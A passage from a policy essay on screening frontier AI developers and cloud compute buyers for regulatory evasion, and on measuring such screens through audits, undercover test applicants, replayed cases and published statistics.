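Frontier developers are much more practical to screen at entry than trucking companies because there are so few of them. FMCSA's six specialists each reviewed about 29 applications a month. If 20 new developers applied in a year, a team of six could spend more than three and a half staff-months on each. The team could interview the founders, read the investment agreements and call previous employers instead of relying on a match score.

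The possible harm is also greater. The Illinois law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A later fine won't undo that, and if New Lab releases its weights publicly, nobody can reliably get them back. Harm on this scale is a reason to refuse a developer even when evasion is fairly unlikely, but refusing an honest developer also does harm. If only ten companies can train frontier models, wrongly refusing an eleventh removes a serious competitor, and the existing ten have a strong incentive to encourage the regulator's doubts.

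For now, screeners have almost no records to match against. California's law is less than a year old, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. The fines are also too small to give a developer much motive to start again as a new company. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new company would presumably face the lower maximum again, but saving $2 million on the next violation would hardly cover the cost of moving a laboratory that earns more than $500 million a year.

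Developers could have stronger motives for evasion if a regulator banned a release or BIS put them on the Entity List. Regulators should collect owners' and managers' histories before then, because the information is much easier to get from a company that has nothing to hide yet.

Recent licensing proposals have mostly focused on the model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, which would help an examiner recognise Old Lab's model. But the bill wouldn't require a check on the record of the people who built the model. The disclosure rules in New York and Illinois come closer to covering a developer's history, though they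 don't create a licence.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If states also shared penalties and the names of the managers involved, a laboratory penalized in Illinois could not hide its record by registering in New York.

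The risk of political misuse is a serious objection to any power to refuse registration. A governor's appointee could cite a lack of "integrity" to reject a developer whose owner funded an opponent's campaign. FINRA's approach is safer than the British one because its presumption depends on listed events that the applicant can dispute. An AI regulator could likewise refuse only developers that gave a false answer, or that had a proven link to a banned company and aimed to evade the ban. In less certain cases, it could register the developer on conditions, such as extra audits or testing before each release.

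Refusal also does little about models whose weights are already public. If Old Lab had published its weights, hundreds of companies might be running them, and New Lab's use of them would not be evidence of who owned the company. A person barred from registering could still download and modify the model, in most places without anyone's permission. The regulator could only hope to affect the next model, which New Lab would need a great deal of computing power to train.

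The expense of training a frontier model weakens the usual argument that disclosure would burden start-ups. Training with 10²⁶ operations takes at least 2.88 million H100-days on Egan and Heim's figures, which costs about $138 million at $2 per H100-hour. A developer that can pay that much can also pay for the staff time to fill in a form about its founders' previous companies. New York and Illinois could therefore require the form from all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, and keep the fees and heavier duties for large ones.

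New York may not yet have the staff to do much with the answers. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the state's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, a little over three months before the law takes effect.

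## Measuring whether a compute screen works

Agencies that screen applicants tend to report how many they screened and turned away, but these counts can reveal little about whether the screening worked. In 2011, for example, CMS began sorting Medicare providers into three risk levels and checking the riskier ones more strictly. By the end of 2015 it had screened more than 2.4 million applications and existing records, turned down over 23,000 applications, and deactivated or revoked more than 703,000 records, GAO reported in 2016. CMS estimated that this had kept $2.4 billion from going to ineligible providers. But it had no measures of progress towards its goals, and investigators could not say "conclusively" whether the new checks had kept ineligible providers from enrolling, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Provider revalidation a lone bright spot amid gaps in enrollment screening*.

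The 703,000 removals included providers who had stopped billing Medicare. They also included some eligible providers, perhaps because CMS's letter had gone to the wrong office. CMS officials didn't want a target for removals because contractors might do careless work to meet it. A cloud provider would risk the same carelessness if it judged its compliance team by the number of customers the team refused.

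A very low count is just as hard to interpret. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asks financial firms about their sanctions screening, and its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 95% of the firms that screened had found no real sanctions match among their clients since 2022. Most of these firms may have no sanctioned clients, but a broken screen would produce the same result.

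### What flags show when evaders are rare

Suppose 10,000 companies apply to rent compute and 100 of them are evaders. The screen flags 80% of the evaders and 5% of the honest companies.

| | Evaders | Honest companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Cleared | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 companies the screen flags, 80 are evaders, a precision of 14%. Precision is low because honest companies outnumber evaders 99 to 1, so flagging even a small share of them produces most of the flags. If only 10 of the 10,000 were evaders, the same screen would flag 8 of them and about 500 honest companies, for a precision of 1.6%. A fall in precision can therefore mean that fewer evaders are applying.

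Investigating all 575 flagged companies would reveal the 80 evaders among them, but not whether the screen missed 20 others or 200.

Overall accuracy doesn't help either. This screen is right about 95% of applicants, but a provider that cleared everyone would be right about 99%.

The American government has run into this problem with E-Verify, its system for checking whether new employees may legally work in the country. In a 2009 evaluation, the research company Westat estimated that about 96% of E-Verify's initial findings were correct, but that it cleared about 54% of the people who were not allowed to work, mainly because they used false identities that it could not detect. According to USCIS, the agency that runs E-Verify, a later evaluation estimated that about 176,000 of 191,000 final refusals were correct. (USCIS gives this as 94%, though the rounded counts work out at 92%.) That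 is good precision, but Good Morning America pointed out that the study did not show how many people with fake documents got through.

### Auditing customers who passed

The direct way to look for missed evaders is to pick cleared customers at random and investigate them thoroughly. In the example, an audit of 500 would on average find

500 × 20/9,425 ≈ 1.06 evaders

The chance that it finds none is about

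(1 − 500/9,425)²⁰ ≈ 34%

An audit that finds no evaders is therefore weak evidence that the screen is good. If the screen had missed 55 evaders, its recall would be only 80/135, or 59%, but the audit would still have about a 5% chance of finding none of them. The auditor would have to investigate about 1,300 customers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 evaders.

An auditor can do much better by sampling more heavily where evaders are likely to be. Suppose 1,000 of the cleared customers are young companies with large orders, and 15 of the 20 missed evaders are among them. An audit of 400 of these companies and 100 of the other customers would find about six evaders. Each evader found among the young companies represents 2.5 in that group, because the auditor checked 400 of the 1,000. The auditor still needs to check the other 100 customers to have a chance of discovering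 that evaders are not where they were expected to be. But each evader found there would represent 84, so the estimate could vary widely depending on whether the sample happened to include one.

All of this assumes that the auditor can recognise an evader from the evidence. The random visits to medical suppliers in South Florida worked well because a missing office is obvious. GAO also checked Medicare's address records from early 2013, after the stricter screening began, and estimated that 23,400 of 105,234 practice addresses were potentially ineligible, for example because they were vacant. A nominee with a real office would pass both checks. If an audit of compute customers exposes only half of the evaders it examines, the auditor should double its estimate of how many the screen missed.

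### Sending test applicants

With test applicants, the tester knows the right answer in advance. If a screen detects 40 of 50 sham applicants, its estimated recall is 80%. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where n is the number of tests, p is the share detected, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 40 out of 50, this gives about 67% to 89%. The formula assumes the tests are independent, but fifty copies of one application sent through the same software are closer to a single test.

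The result also applies only to the kinds of evasion tested. Suppose a tester tries five disguises ten times each, and the screen catches every applicant except the ten who use nominees. It has detected 40 out of 50, or 80%. But if half of all real evaders use nominees, its recall in practice is 50%. A tester should therefore report each disguise separately, although ten tests of one disguise give only a very rough estimate. Even ten detections out of ten are consistent with a true detection rate of 72%.

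Some of this testing can be done without deceiving anyone. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* describes a tool that runs test data through firms' screening systems. The FCA had used it as part of a review of over 90 firms. In the 2026 results, 90% of the alerts correctly identified the sanctioned party when the name was an exact match, and 75% did when the spelling varied slightly. These percentages may exclude names that raised no alert, in which case recall was lower. The tests also showed that some systems skipped one-word names by default and others failed on names that were too long.

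BIS could build a similar file of invented compute buyers and have providers run it through their software. The FCA's *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) describes a useful model, an artificial dataset with known laundering patterns hidden in it. But a software test doesn't cover the people who handle the alerts. At one bank, the FCA found that analysts trying to meet internal targets had skipped a mandatory step and missed a link to a sanctioned shipowner. Only an undercover applicant would test how staff behave under that kind of pressure.

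**Choosing the cases.** The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, sends undercover testers with hidden weapons or fake bombs. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* (2019) explains that one of TSA's two testing offices bases its scenarios on current intelligence and picks airports at random across regions and sizes. That office ran 280 tests of a single scenario in fiscal year 2016. The government classifies the detection rates, but if screeners had caught 80%, the 95% interval would have been about 75% to 84%. The other office chose scenarios largely by staff judgement, and GAO told it to take more account of risk.

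Someone testing a compute screen could start with evasion methods from indictments and add some that nobody has yet been caught using. To measure false alarms, they should also send through honest applicants with unusual features, such as a founder who once worked for a sanctioned firm.

A test for re-registered firms also needs a predecessor firm, which the invented firms in the nuclear and Medicare tests lacked. The tester could open an account as one company, get it closed by breaking the provider's resale rules, and return three months later under a new name. The new company might keep the old phone number in one version of the test and only the chief engineer's login key in another. The provider would then learn how much an evader has to change to get past the screen.

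Testing a screen with a fictitious company can involve false documents and false statements, which can be crimes, so an outside tester needs written permission from the provider or from a regulator with the power to give it. BIS's enforcement staff should know about the tests, or they may spend weeks investigating the fictitious company. The test should stop before anyone ships chips, and the tester should avoid using real people's identities.

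Tests of a compute screen should be unannounced to the staff who run it. TSA tells only the airport's security director and the local police that testing is about to begin. At a cloud provider, it would probably be enough to tell one lawyer and one senior manager outside sales. Some TSA testers used to return to the same airports repeatedly, which made screeners more likely to recognise them, so TSA now makes testers wait before returning. Compute testers would similarly need new companies, phone numbers and bank cards, and should spread their applications over several months.

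### Replaying past cases

A provider can also run its screen on companies that investigators have since exposed, using only what it could have known when each company applied. To test the screen on Nettrix as it was in its first months, for example, the provider would use the Entity List of early 2020, which included Sugon, and public records of Sugon's managers. It would have to exclude anything published after BIS listed Nettrix in 2025.

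Replay results apply to undiscovered evaders only if those evaders resemble the known ones, who were probably more careless. The results can also be inflated by accident, because a matching rule designed with Nettrix in mind will catch Nettrix. Engineers should therefore set aside some test cases that they never look at during design.

There are still too few chip cases to measure a screen's detection rate precisely. Matching on people and assets would have flagged three of the five best-documented cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 88%. FMCSA had a better opportunity to measure detection when it loaded known chameleon carriers into ARCHI, but it published no detection rate.

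Banks also recheck past transactions, usually after something has gone wrong. Starling, a British bank, had not screened all its cross-border payments against the full sanctions list. It later reviewed old payments and found a number of potential breaches, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions*. In another case the FCA describes, an alert about one export to Russia led a bank to search its earlier transactions. The bank found a similar one that had passed because a logistics company in a third country hid the destination. The FCA recommends doing such reviews before a breach is known.

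### Estimating the evaders nobody has found

If two separate sources have each found some evaders, the overlap between them suggests how many neither has found. Suppose BIS audits identify 40 evaders in a year, foreign customs officers identify 30, and 12 companies are on both lists. BIS found 12 of the 30 that customs found, or 40%. If it found 40% of all evaders, the total is

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

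The two lists contain 58 different companies, which leaves 42 that nobody has found. The US Census Bureau uses this method to check each census against a separate survey. It estimated that the 2020 census undercounted Hispanic residents by about 5%.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a company more likely to be on the other. Chip investigations rarely meet this condition, because officials follow up newspaper stories and journalists read indictments. If tips between BIS and customs raised the overlap from 12 to 20, the estimated total would fall to 60, leaving 10 unfound. Careless evaders also raise the overlap and lower the estimate, because they are easy for everyone to catch.

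For E-Verify, Westat instead built a model from Census Bureau and labour data, the system's own records and the views of immigration experts. It estimated that unauthorised workers made up 6.2% of all cases, with the system stopping 2.9% of all cases and clearing the other 3.3%. Under other plausible assumptions, the share of unauthorised workers cleared ranged from 37% to 64%, and Westat warned that such estimates were too imprecise to track changes over time. A compute regulator would have even more trouble, since the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom.

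### Comparing providers and waiting for results

A regulator could introduce a new check at a few randomly chosen providers first, then compare them with providers that haven't started. CMS rechecked Medicare's existing providers in phases, so if it had randomized the order among similar providers, it could have compared later fraud in the early and late groups. BIS can't do this for the November rule, which took effect everywhere on one day, but it could for a check the rule leaves out, such as one for predecessors.

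This comparison assumes that evaders don't switch providers. Suppose two groups of providers each admit 10 evaders a month. One group then adopts the check and admits only 4, and the other 6 go to the group without it. A regulator comparing 4 with 16 might conclude that the check stops three-quarters of evaders, although the two groups together still admit 20. The regulator should therefore count evaders across the whole market, or introduce the check in an entire region at once.

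Later outcomes are easier to collect. A provider can follow the customers it cleared and count how many end up on the Entity List, lose track of their chips or break their contracts. CMS has done something like this since 2013, when it began sending contractors regular reports on health care providers' licences, and it added criminal convictions in 2015. Under BIS's November rule, suppliers' monthly reports on American-headquartered buyers in the five restricted countries will have to name any additional end users, according to National Law Review. BIS could check those names again a year later.

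The main assumption is that violations come to light within the follow-up period. According to the FCA, more than a third of the breaches that British financial firms reported in 2025 had happened in earlier years, and firms took an average of 116 days to report a breach after identifying it. Nettrix operated for more than five years before BIS listed it, so a provider that looked back after one year would have counted it as honest. A provider also can't use this method to measure how many refused customers were honest, because it has no outcomes for them.

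### What screening costs honest customers

In the 10,000-company example, a provider that refused everyone it flagged would turn away 495 honest companies. It could estimate how many of its refusals are wrong by having a second team, which doesn't know the original decisions, review a random sample of them.

Counting successful appeals is likely to understate how many buyers a screen wrongly refuses. In spring 2008, about 0.5% of E-Verify cases involved workers who contested an initial mismatch and won, but Westat estimated that 0.7% involved authorised workers whom the system had failed to clear at first. So roughly three in ten of those authorised workers never corrected the mistake, some because their employer hadn't told them about it. A start-up refused without a reason is in much the same position and may just try another provider.

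A provider also has to decide what counts as a mistake, and it makes more sense to classify each result by what the customer turned out to be than by whether the system compared the data correctly. USCIS does not count some of these mismatches as system errors, because the system correctly detected that the data disagreed. By that logic, flagging an honest company that shares an address with a sanctioned one is never an error, however long the company has to wait.

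Delay can matter as much as refusal to a company with a deadline. The FCA found that about 44% of British firms said they resolved name alerts within one working day on average, while over a quarter took three to five days. Even when the average is short, a few customers may have waited months, so a provider should also report how long the slowest tenth of alerts took.

The cost per confirmed evader is most useful for comparing two settings of the same screen. At $10,000 per investigation, checking all 575 flagged companies costs $5.75 million, or about $72,000 for each of the 80 evaders caught. If a looser setting flagged 90% of evaders and 10% of honest companies, the provider would investigate 1,080 companies and catch 90 evaders, at an average of $120,000 each. Catching the ten extra evaders would cost another $5.05 million, or $505,000 each. That might be worth paying to stop a buyer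 of 10,000 chips, but probably not a buyer of 50.

Some of the business that a screen drives away will go to sellers who don't screen. According to National Law Review, after the United States tightened its controls on China, demand for advanced chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, partly because data centres in those countries were renting computing power to Chinese companies. A regulator could look for this displacement by comparing growth at providers inside and outside a screening scheme, but faster growth outside the scheme wouldn't prove it, since those providers may just be cheaper. Test applications can give more direct evidence if the tester applies to another provider after each refusal.

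### What to publish

Evaders could use exact test results to learn which disguises work, which is a good reason to withhold the details until the provider has fixed the fault. The overall detection rate reveals much less, and without it, outsiders can't tell whether a screen is good at detecting evaders or just runs many checks.

| Who publishes | Results | Information needed to judge them |
|---|---|---|
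| Provider | Applications, flags, refusals and withdrawals; typical and longest delays; appeals won; cost per confirmed evader | What it counts as a flag and as a confirmed evader |
| Regulator | Recall in undercover tests, with intervals; evaders found by random audits; known cases the screens missed; signs of business moving to unscreened sellers | Broad kinds of evasion tested; how it chose the providers |
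| Outside auditor | Share of sampled refusals that were wrong; evaders found among sampled cleared customers | Sample sizes; who paid for the audit; who knew about it beforehand |
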